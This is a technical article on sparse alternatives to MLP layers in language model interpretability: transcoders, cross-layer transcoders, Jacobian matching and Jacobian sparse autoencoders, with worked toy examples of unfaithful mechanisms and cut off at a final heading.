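# Alternatives to transcoders for sparse replacement of MLP layers

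## MLP layers, transcoders and the tests a replacement must pass

A transcoder is a wide neural network trained to imitate one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer of a language model, with only a few of its units active at a time. The MLP layer's neurons are hard to describe because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder's units are meant to be easier to describe, and since 2024 researchers have used them to trace how a model arrives at a particular output. Critics doubt that a transcoder always computes the layer's output in the way the layer does, and their doubt has led to several rival designs.

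### The layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. In each block of the model, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, then an MLP layer processes each token's vector separately. Both layers add their outputs to the residual stream.

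In its plain form the MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them:

MLP(x) = W_out·σ(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector. Its row of W_in determines which inputs activate it, and it adds its column of W_out, scaled by its activation, to the output.

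Many newer models, including the Gemma and Llama families, use gated MLPs. Each neuron computes two dot products with the input, g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x, and its activation is σ(g)·u. A third matrix, W_down, maps the activations back to the residual stream. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each neuron as two units, one per sign. In the layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B that they study most closely, 10,240 neurons become 20,480 units.

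If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, describing the layer would be long work but simple work. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also give, is superposition: the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it smears each concept over many of them. A description of such a neuron turns into either a list of odd companions or a phrase too vague to predict anything. (Shabalin and Piotrowski have evidence that neurons are easier to describe than this suggests, if one looks only at their strongest activations.)

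### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. For an activation vector a, it computes

z = S(W_enc·a + b_enc) and then â = W_dec·z + b_dec

where z is much longer than a, and S is a function that sets almost all of its entries to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. Training pushes â towards a while keeping z sparse. The early recipe for S was ReLU plus a penalty on the total activation. TopK keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, which fixes the number of active features in advance, and JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold.

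An SAE on an MLP layer's output makes what the layer wrote readable, but reveals little about how the layer produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a "Polish surname" feature before the MLP layer activates some feature after it. We still wouldn't know whether an English surname would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature stays off in some sentences where the Polish feature is active. This is because the path between the two features runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes with the input.

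A transcoder keeps the SAE's shape and changes the target. It receives the MLP layer's input x and has to predict the layer's output:

f(x) = W_dec·S(W_enc·x + b_enc) + b_dec

Dunefsky and colleagues train it to minimise ‖MLP(x) − f(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with λ setting how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Each feature now has an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes back to it. The direct contribution of an early feature to a later one on the same token is therefore

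(activation of the early feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

and the second factor, the virtual weight, is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights without running the model. For an SAE at the same site, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, both factors depend on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues tried out the advantage in blind case studies, in which they were not allowed to read the text that activated a feature. For one feature of GPT-2 small, connections to earlier features for semicolons, surnames and years led them to guess that it marks semicolons inside bracketed academic citations, and when they looked at the text, it did.

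Two earlier groups proposed the idea, under the names "MLP stretchers" and "predicting future activations", before Dunefsky and colleagues tested it properly in 2024. Attribution graphs map the units active on one prompt and how they influence each other and the output. They use transcoders in place of the MLP layers so that each influence becomes a simple product like the one above.

Two variants matter for what follows. The skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output:

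f(x) = W_dec·S(W_enc·x + b_enc) + W_skip·x + b_dec

The reason is that a ReLU MLP layer behaves like a linear map of fairly high rank near any given input, while a transcoder with 32 active features can only provide a map of rank 32 at most. The added map handles the part of the layer's computation that is the same linear operation on every token.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT approximates layer ℓ's MLP output as a sum over features from layers 1 to ℓ, and each feature has a separate decoder for each layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Swapping a model's MLP layers for its CLT gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest CLT, which had 10 million features,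 predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the set contained only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore hold the attention patterns fixed in their attribution graphs and add correction terms that restore the original model's exact activations on the prompt under study. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, without an explanation of where they come from. The learned features are also not always clean. For example, one feature in a graph about Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

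### Measuring a stand-in

L0 is the average number of units active on a token, so a lower L0 leaves fewer units to describe. Ameisen and colleagues report an L0 of 88 for their largest CLT on the small model and 235 for the one on Haiku.

Reconstruction error is the distance between the replacement's output and the layer's. Its raw form is mean squared error (MSE). Dividing the MSE by the variance of the layer's output gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always returning the layer's average output.

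Replacement loss is how much predictions get worse when the replacement layer is put into the model. It is calculated as either the increase in next-token cross-entropy loss or the KL divergence between the original and modified models' probabilities, which also registers changes that don't hurt accuracy.

These last two tests are distinct, though their results move together within a single family of networks. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a clean power law between MSE and both forms of replacement loss when L0 is fixed and only the SAE's size varies. The relationship doesn't hold across designs, because reconstruction error weights every direction of the output equally and later layers do not. A replacement that misses 5% of the variance can therefore do more damage than one that misses 40%, if the 5% includes the direction that determines the next word and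 the 40% lies in directions that later layers don't use.

SAEs trained "end to end" show most clearly that a replacement can preserve a model's predictions while reconstructing its activations poorly. They are trained on the KL divergence of the model's final predictions, with no reconstruction term, as described in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), an ordinary SAE at layer 6 raised the model's loss by 0.144 with 69 features active per token, while an end-to-end SAE raised it by 0.145 with 28. But the end-to-end SAE had much higher reconstruction error at later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern on Gemma 3 4B, where the most active neurons plus one trained linear correction gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU.

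Neither measure shows how the stand-in computes its output. That requires the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For example, a toy layer that computes y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂ has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). If x₂ is exactly twice x₁ in all the test text, a stand-in that computes y₁ = x₂/2 and y₂ = 3x₁ will always match the layer, so its reconstruction error and replacement loss will be zero. Both return (1, 3) for the input (1, 2), for instance. But the stand-in's Jacobian has rows (0, ½) and (3, 0). If x₁ alone rises to 1.1, the layer returns (1.1, 3.1) and the stand-in returns (1, 3.3).

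The two matrices can be compared by flattening each into a vector and taking the cosine similarity. A value of 1 means they have the same local behaviour up to scale, and 0 means they have no relation. The similarity is 0.57 for the toy pair, and Shabalin and Piotrowski measured about 0.3 for a real transcoder on Gemma 3 4B.

The broader property is mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement computes its output in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues test it by perturbing both the original model and its replacement and comparing the downstream changes. One layer after the perturbation, the changes agree fairly well (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compound in later layers.

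### Describing units automatically

A transcoder can have millions of features, so language models write most of the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that first runs the model being studied over 10 million tokens and records where each feature is active. An "explainer" model (Llama 3.1 70B) then receives 40 short passages with the active tokens highlighted and writes a sentence about what they have in common. For a feature active in phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the explainer described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features.

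If the explainer is given only the passages with the strongest activations, it tends to produce a specific description that fails on weaker activations. Passages from the whole range can lead to a description too broad to be useful.

A second language model then uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on new text. The three common ways to score the description are simulation, detection and fuzzing. In simulation, the model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. Detection is coarser and needs much less compute, because the model only judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.

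These scores are less reliable than they look. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored SAE features while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. On every metric tested, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture did. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable metric. Averages over many features were more stable than scores for single features, so comparing averages within one pipeline has some value, but comparing scores between papers has little.

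### Are transcoder features easier to describe than SAE features?

Dunefsky and colleagues had examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features by hand, without knowing which were which. They could make sense of 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE, which is no real difference. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) ran a larger test in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, using the automatic pipeline and the same TopK sparsity for every network. They trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of four models, and plain transcoders only on the smallest. The results with 32 features active per token were as follows (a dash means no result).

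| Model | Network | Fuzzing score (%) | Detection score (%) | Rise in cross-entropy loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 1.10 |
| | Transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 1.23 |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.49 |
| | Transcoder | – | – | – |
| | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 1.50 |
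| | Transcoder | – | – | – |
| | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 1.60 |
| | Transcoder | – | – | – |
| | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.53 |

The skip transcoder has the best description scores and the lowest replacement loss in every comparison. The plain transcoder's features are easier to describe than the SAE's, but its replacement loss is higher, and nearly double the SAE's with 64 active features (1.46% against 0.79%). Dunefsky and colleagues had found that plain transcoders matched or beat SAEs on replacement loss, but they used a different sparsity method and mostly larger models, so the result may depend on training details.

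The skip transcoder's scores cover only its features, not the skip map, a dense matrix that computes part of the layer's output. Nobody has described this matrix, and Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work.

Nobody knows what the right features are in real models, so *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. On this model, a transcoder's normalised error was 3.8 times lower than an SAE's, and its decoder vectors had a 53% higher average cosine similarity to the true ones. This is decent evidence for preferring transcoders to SAEs on MLP layers, though a layer built to be sparse is the most favourable case for a transcoder.

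### How complete are the descriptions?

A description with a detection score of 80% may still miss much of what a feature does. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a much harder test. They removed the transcoder's encoder and tried to run the model on the descriptions instead.

Paulo and Belrose trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and had a language model describe every feature. Then, for each of 10,000 passages, Llama 3 8B read each description and rated on a ten-step scale how strongly the feature should be active on the last token, giving about 327 million ratings in total. The ratings were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them, feature by feature, to match the distribution of true activations. They kept the 32 highest rescaled values for each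 passage, passed them through the transcoder's decoder and put the result back into Pythia.

The untouched model had a loss of 3.19 nats per token on these passages. Inserting the transcoder with its true activations raised the loss to roughly that of a Pythia-160M checkpoint a quarter of the way through training. This makes the damage look larger than the 0.73% loss increase in the table above, for a skip transcoder of the same size on the same model. With every activation predicted from its description, the loss matched that of a checkpoint that had seen only 10 to 15% of the training data. Setting the output to zero did about as badly. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

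The predictor switches on too many features that should be inactive. Only about one feature in a thousand is active on any token, so even if the predictor were right about 99% of the inactive ones, it would switch on more than 300 by mistake, compared with the 32 that should be active. Paulo and Belrose measured about 80% accuracy on inactive features, which means some 6,500 mistakes per token. Detection scoring doesn't reveal this because half of its test passages contain the feature. A description like "words about returning" does well when the alternative is a random passage, but badly when thousands of other features must be predicted inactive on the same word.

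The rewritten model did beat zeroing when Paulo and Belrose rescaled to the true activations on the test passages themselves. They expect more calibration data to have the same effect, but lacked the resources to check. A stronger predictor than an 8-billion-parameter model might also do better. Even so, a description can score well and still leave out most of what is needed to reproduce the feature.

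For any sparse replacement for an MLP layer, whatever its units are, we should ask whether it computes its output the way the layer does and whether its units can be described.

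## How a transcoder can match an MLP's output by a different mechanism

An SAE's features only have to describe an activation vector correctly. Researchers read a transcoder's features as steps in the model's computation, and those steps can be wrong even when the transcoder's output matches the MLP's. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) says he underestimated this difference between SAEs and transcoders when transcoders came into use in 2024.

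He thinks there is a limit to how far a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the MLP's, because the transcoder has only one nonlinearity and must reproduce the true output of every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But his toy model, which he presents in an informal note with low confidence throughout, shows that a transcoder can still use the wrong mechanism within a single layer.

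### A layer that computes absolute values

The layer in the toy model returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a sparsity penalty learns almost exactly the layer's own neurons.

Olah then makes one input appear again and again: p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]. The layer has no special treatment for p. Three of its neurons are active, one for each of the first three entries. But when p makes up 5% of the training data, the transcoder gains a feature that computes

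p·ReLU(λp·x − b)

This "datapoint feature" is active at p and writes p to the output, using one active unit instead of three. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, p·x is 3 at p, so the activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is p, which is correct.

The feature computes the same output differently. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer returns [1.1, 1, 1, 0, …] and the feature returns [1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, …]. On the first three dimensions, the layer's Jacobian at p is the identity matrix, because each output depends only on its own input, while the feature's Jacobian is all ones. The two matrices differ by 1 in six places, so the squared differences sum to 6. An attribution graph built on this feature would show the second and third inputs influencing the first output, which they don't do in the layer.

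At [1, 1, 0, …], p·x is only 2, so the datapoint feature outputs nothing and the ordinary features must produce the output. In the trained transcoder, the features for the first three entries have rotated so that they stay inactive at p, because the datapoint feature already produces the full output there. This rotation can cause errors on other inputs, as a crude hand-made version shows. Suppose the feature for x₁ computes x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, and the features for x₂ and x₃ follow the same pattern. All three are 0 at p, and they give the right output if one of the three inputs is positive and the other two are zero. At [1, 1, 0, …], however, they return [½, ½, 0, …], half of the correct answer.

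Datapoint features need both repetition and a sparsity penalty. The three ordinary features already give the exact output at p, so adding a datapoint feature helps only by reducing the penalty. It saves two active units whenever p appears, but a random input almost never lands on p, so the feature is almost never useful unless the data repeats p. The average saving is twice the product of p's share of the data and the penalty per unit. When Olah varied the repetition and the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

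(He measured memorisation by taking a feature's output at p, finding its length in the direction of p, and subtracting the largest of its first three entries, with negative results counted as zero. The datapoint feature above scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and an ordinary feature scores 0. He calls the measure crude.)

Some datapoint features are correct, because language models do memorise some texts. But a feature for a much-copied text could look the same whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did. Text collections are full of repeated licences, boilerplate and famous quotations, so there are many opportunities for false datapoint features to form. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might compute a different function from the model's, and would then fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that broad training data reduce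 the problem. Broad data do expose more wrong mechanisms, but they still contain repeated texts.

*Sparse Transformer* offers some further evidence from a larger network whose true output vectors are known. The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01, but its decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Reconstruction error can therefore be very low even when the individual units are quite wrong. This doesn't prove that the transcoder used a different mechanism, since training may have stopped short of the best solution.

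### Why few active features limit the Jacobian

Part of the mismatch follows from sparsity itself. Take one token, and let A be the set of features active on it. For small enough changes in the input x, the set stays the same and each active feature responds linearly. With e_i for feature i's encoder vector and d_i for its decoder vector, the transcoder's Jacobian is

J(x) = Σ_{i in A} d_i e_iᵀ

Each term is an outer product whose columns are all multiples of d_i, so it has rank 1 and its output can vary only along d_i. The rank of a sum of rank-1 matrices cannot exceed the number of terms, so the rank of J(x) cannot exceed the number of active features. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) gives this limit as a reason why transcoders match the layer's Jacobian less well than a design built from larger linear maps.

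In the toy model the layer's Jacobian at p has rank 3, so no single feature can match it. How close could one get? The answer depends on the singular values of the layer's Jacobian, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The best matrix of rank k keeps the k largest singular values, and its cosine similarity with the full Jacobian is

√(sum of the k largest squared singular values / sum of all squared singular values)

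At p there are three singular values of 1, so a single feature can reach a cosine similarity of at most √(1/3), or about 0.58. The datapoint feature reaches this maximum, but its response along p is three times too steep, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. Setting λ to ⅓ and b to 0 would give the right output and steepness at p, and would cut the squared difference from 6 to 2. But the feature would then also be active at [1, 0, 0, …], where it would write [⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, …]. The feature needs its large negative bias to single out p, and with that bias it needs a steeper slope to produce the right output there.

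If a layer's Jacobian has 1,000 equal singular values, a transcoder with 50 active features can reach a similarity of at most √0.05, or about 0.22. Real singular values are unequal, so the limit is higher, but some of the shortfall in a measured similarity such as the 0.3 on Gemma 3 4B may come from this limit rather than from badly chosen features.

A skip transcoder's linear map only partly overcomes the limit, because the map is the same on every token. If 32 features are active on one token and a different 32 on another, the transcoder's Jacobian can differ between the two tokens by a matrix of rank at most 64. In an ordinary MLP layer, thousands of neurons may switch on or off between the same two tokens.

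### Jacobian matching

Olah proposes a repair that keeps the transcoder and changes its training. He adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²_F

The subscript F means that the squares of all the entries are added up. The justification for using the Jacobian is that it stays the same when a layer's weights change without changing what the layer computes. This happens, for example, when the neurons are reordered, or when a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias are doubled and its output weights are halved. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum of the outer products of the active neurons' input and output weights. If we know the Jacobian at many inputs, we know which neurons are active together and what they jointly do.

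Calculating a full Jacobian for every training token would take far too much compute. But the penalty equals the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² over random vectors v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each draw of v requires only the two networks' responses to a small change along v, which take little compute to calculate.

The datapoint feature allows a small check. The difference between its Jacobian and the layer's has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. We multiply this difference by a vector v whose three entries are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The squared length of the product is 12 for the 2 vectors whose entries all have the same sign, and 4 for the other 6. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6, which equals the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

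In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three entries were still slightly rotated. Olah doesn't claim the penalty is the ideal solution, and he tested it only on toy problems.

He also found that training can get around the penalty by producing features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. For instance, a unit computing ReLU(10x₁ − 9.9) has an activation of 0.1 and a slope of 10 at x₁ = 1. This unit adds little to a sparsity penalty on total activation (an L1 penalty), but its full slope counts in the Jacobian term. The transcoder can therefore use such units to correct its Jacobian while barely increasing the sparsity penalty. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call a similar problem gradient masking.

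The trick depends on the difference between penalising the sum of activations and penalising the number of active units. Olah reduces this difference by applying a tanh function to the activations, so that a weakly active unit is penalised nearly as much as a strongly active one. One could also penalise each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the product of the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors.

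Matching the MLP's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Suppose a model in superposition spreads one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. When only this concept is present, all ten neurons are active. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the concept and nine small ones for the other things those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched all ten singular values would reproduce a side effect of how the model represents concepts in superposition.

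This makes Jacobian similarity harder to interpret. If each of the nine small singular values were 0.3 times the large one, a transcoder that captured the concept perfectly and ignored the rest would score 1/√1.81, or about 0.74. Nobody knows how large the small singular values are in a real layer, or what score an ideal transcoder would get as a result. A score near 1 is still good evidence of faithfulness near the tested inputs, but a middling score is ambiguous because even a transcoder that captures the concept perfectly could get one.

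### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

A per-layer transcoder has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own input, which limits how far its mechanism can differ from the model's. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) relax this requirement. A feature that reads at layer 1 can write directly to the MLP output of layer 10, whatever the model computed in between. This lets one feature represent a concept that several consecutive layers strengthen, but it is misleading when layer 5 computes something new that layer 10 needs.

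*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, by Lange and colleagues, argues that the usual training objective rewards this kind of shortcut. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for feature i at layer ℓ is

λ tanh(c·‖W_dec,i‖·a_i)

where a_i is the feature's activation and ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. The length of a joined vector grows slowly. If a feature writes to nine layers with a decoder vector of length 1 for each, the joined vector has length √9 = 3. Nine separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 9. The tanh widens the gap further, because it levels off for large values. In a TopK CLT, which only counts active features, the extra decoder vectors cost nothing at all.

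The toy case is a two-layer model with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

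The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one input combination for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same model found the second step, with features that read e, f, g and h.

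The lookup features closely resemble datapoint features. The model has only 16 possible inputs, so each is a repeated data point. For a "true" input, one active feature replaces three neurons. The small number of inputs is also the example's main weakness, because real text is far more varied and a lookup table for it might need too many features to be worth learning.

One commenter objected that the CLT is right on all 16 inputs, so the researchers should show inputs on which it is wrong, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. The commenter thought a wrong account of the mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange liked the suggested test but considers faithfulness the stronger requirement, since two different methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers. Another commenter pointed out that one layer is enough for the task and asked whether it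 matters that the CLT uses only one. The reply was that the model uses two steps, and that a CLT is meant to reveal them.

We can build a shortcut by hand by adding up four units in a single layer, ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. For all inputs between −1 and 1, the sum equals i exactly, so neither fractional inputs in this range nor the Jacobian with respect to a, b, c and d would reveal a difference. Outside this range the two can differ. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the model returns 1 and the shortcut returns 0. They also differ if someone intervenes between the layers. With a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, both e and g are 1 and the answer is 1. If we set e to 0 before the second layer, the model's answer drops to 0, while the shortcut still returns 1. The shortcut would therefore give the wrong answer about what happens when one of the model's intermediate steps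 fails, even if it never made a mistake on ordinary inputs.

It is less clear whether this happens in real language models. On GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. They also compared how the two methods explain Gemma 2 2B's prediction of the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. In the per-layer transcoders' explanation, general features for lists of present-tense verbs worked alongside features for the licence, whereas the CLT's explanation looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers acknowledge that the CLT's explanation could be right.

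*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a partial counterexample, a CLT for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base that selects the K strongest features across all layers together. Most of the active features were in the intermediate layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, even though the design doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors and so could favor the first layers. This shows that a CLT's features don't have to concentrate in the first layers. But a feature in an intermediate layer can also skip later steps, so the result doesn't show that the CLT is faithful.

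Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the weights of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. This evidence is weak because a feature that correctly summarises several layers would also be unlike any single neuron.

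An obvious fix is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers is penalised as much as nine features that each write to one. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

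### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah divides complaints about transcoders into those about faithfulness, or whether the transcoder captures the model's real mechanism, and those about simplicity, or whether it describes that mechanism in the cleanest way. For example, a model might represent a quantity as a position on a smooth curve, and a transcoder might approximate the curve with hundreds of separate features. The description would be accurate but much longer than necessary. He thinks this makes the model harder to understand, whereas a failure of faithfulness undermines the reason for studying mechanisms at all.

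Many complaints involve both. Lindsey and colleagues object to transcoder features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for "6 + 9 ends in 5", because they are inefficient and miss structure that the model seems to use. The two aims can also conflict. The datapoint feature is simpler than the mechanism it replaces, with one active unit instead of three. The transcoder learns it because the sparsity penalty rewards that simplicity.

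## Jacobian sparse autoencoders: few links between input and output features

A transcoder can use the wrong mechanism because it computes the layer's output itself. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead use the original MLP layer to compute the output. They train one SAE on the layer's input and one on its output, and train both towards features for which each output feature depends on only a few input features. We then have to describe the links between these features, such as "this output feature rises by 0.4 when that input feature rises by 1".

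Each feature of an ordinary SAE may make sense, but one output feature can still depend a little on every active input feature. Farnik and colleagues compare this to a function in a computer program. We can work out what a function with 5 arguments does, but we can hardly do this for one with 32,000, even if every argument has a clear name.

### The design

Both SAEs use TopK, so at most k features are active in each of them on any token. The input SAE has an encoder e_x and a decoder d_x, the output SAE has e_y and d_y, and f is the MLP layer. For a token with MLP input x, the steps are

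s_x = e_x(x) and x̂ = d_x(s_x)

y = f(x)

s_y = e_y(y) and ŷ = d_y(s_y)

The vectors s_x and s_y hold the activations of the input and output features. A further function expresses how the output features depend on the input features:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

It runs from right to left. τ_k keeps the k largest input features, d_x decodes them into a vector, f is the unchanged MLP layer, and e_y encodes the layer's output into output features. The Jacobian J of this function contains the links, because J_ij is the rate at which output feature i changes with input feature j. The training loss is

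L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) · Σ|J_ij|

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third adds up the sizes of all links, and λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 0, training produces two ordinary SAEs. (The Jacobian matching that Olah proposes uses the same kind of matrix differently, as a target for a transcoder to imitate.)

Farnik and colleagues first tried training the output SAE on f(x̂), the layer's output for the reconstructed input. Training was unstable because every change in the input SAE also changed the output SAE's training data, which were meaningless early in training. So they train the output SAE on the layer's true output instead.

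Jacobian SAEs leave the layer's mechanism intact, but the links are defined by the layer's response to x̂, not x. They therefore miss any effect of the parts of x that the input SAE fails to reconstruct, as well as any part of y that the output SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Computing the Jacobian

For a model whose residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, each SAE might have 32,000 features. The Jacobian for one token then has 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a billion, and the Jacobians for a training batch of 1,000 tokens have about a trillion in total.

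Nearly all of these entries are zero. An output feature outside the top k stays at zero after a small change in the input, so its whole row is zero. The column of an inactive input feature is also zero, because τ_k discards any small increase in that feature. τ_k doesn't change the value of s_x, which already has only k active features. With k = 32, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token remain, about a million times fewer than in the full Jacobian.

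Standard software for computing derivatives would still need k separate passes through the layer. For a plain MLP layer, the chain rule gives the remaining entries directly:

J_active = E · W_2 · diag(φ′(z)) · W_1 · D

W_1 and W_2 are the layer's input and output matrices, z holds the neurons' inputs, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function at each of those inputs. E contains the encoder rows of the active output features, and D contains the decoder columns of the active input features. The calculation takes three matrix multiplications and a few operations that take less compute.

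On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training one ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, and two would take 66, so the penalty adds only about 9% to the training time.

### Dense weights can give sparse links

Take a layer with two ReLU neurons and no biases, between two input features and two output features, and suppose that

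W_1·D = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and E·W_2 = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, −0.5]]

One neuron receives the sum of the two input features and the other receives their difference. Both neurons write to both output features. If the input features have activations 3 and 1, the neurons have activations 4 and 2, and the output features have activations 3 and 1. Both slopes are 1, so the Jacobian is

[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, −0.5]] · [[1, 1], [1, −1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

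Each output feature depends on one input feature, although none of the eight numbers we started with is zero. A reader commenting on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik's post announcing the paper, asked why she didn't simply prune the model's weights. This example gives one answer, because removing any of the connections would change the result even though there are only two links between input and output features.

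Swapping the activations of the input features to 1 and 3 makes the difference negative, so the second neuron turns off. Its slope is then 0, and every entry of the Jacobian becomes 0.5. The links therefore depend on the input, unlike a transcoder's virtual weights. The same two features can have a strong link on one token and a weak one on another, so links have to be measured on text.

The penalty is 2 in both cases (1 + 1 and 4 × 0.5), before multiplying by λ/k². Shrinking links lowers the penalty, as does removing them, which makes the experimental results harder to interpret.

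The penalty can also reward merging features that the layer treats separately, as in Olah's absolute-value layer with its repeated input p = [1, 1, 1, 0, …]. If the SAEs have separate features for the first three entries, there are three links of size 1 at p, and the penalty is 3. If each SAE has one feature that points along p, there is a single link of size 1, the penalty is 1, and both SAEs still reconstruct p perfectly. The single link is accurate, because raising all three inputs together raises all three outputs, but it hides that the layer computes the three outputs independently. Keeping the original layer makes the links between features accurate but doesn't ensure that the SAEs find the right features.

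### Are there fewer links, or only weaker ones?

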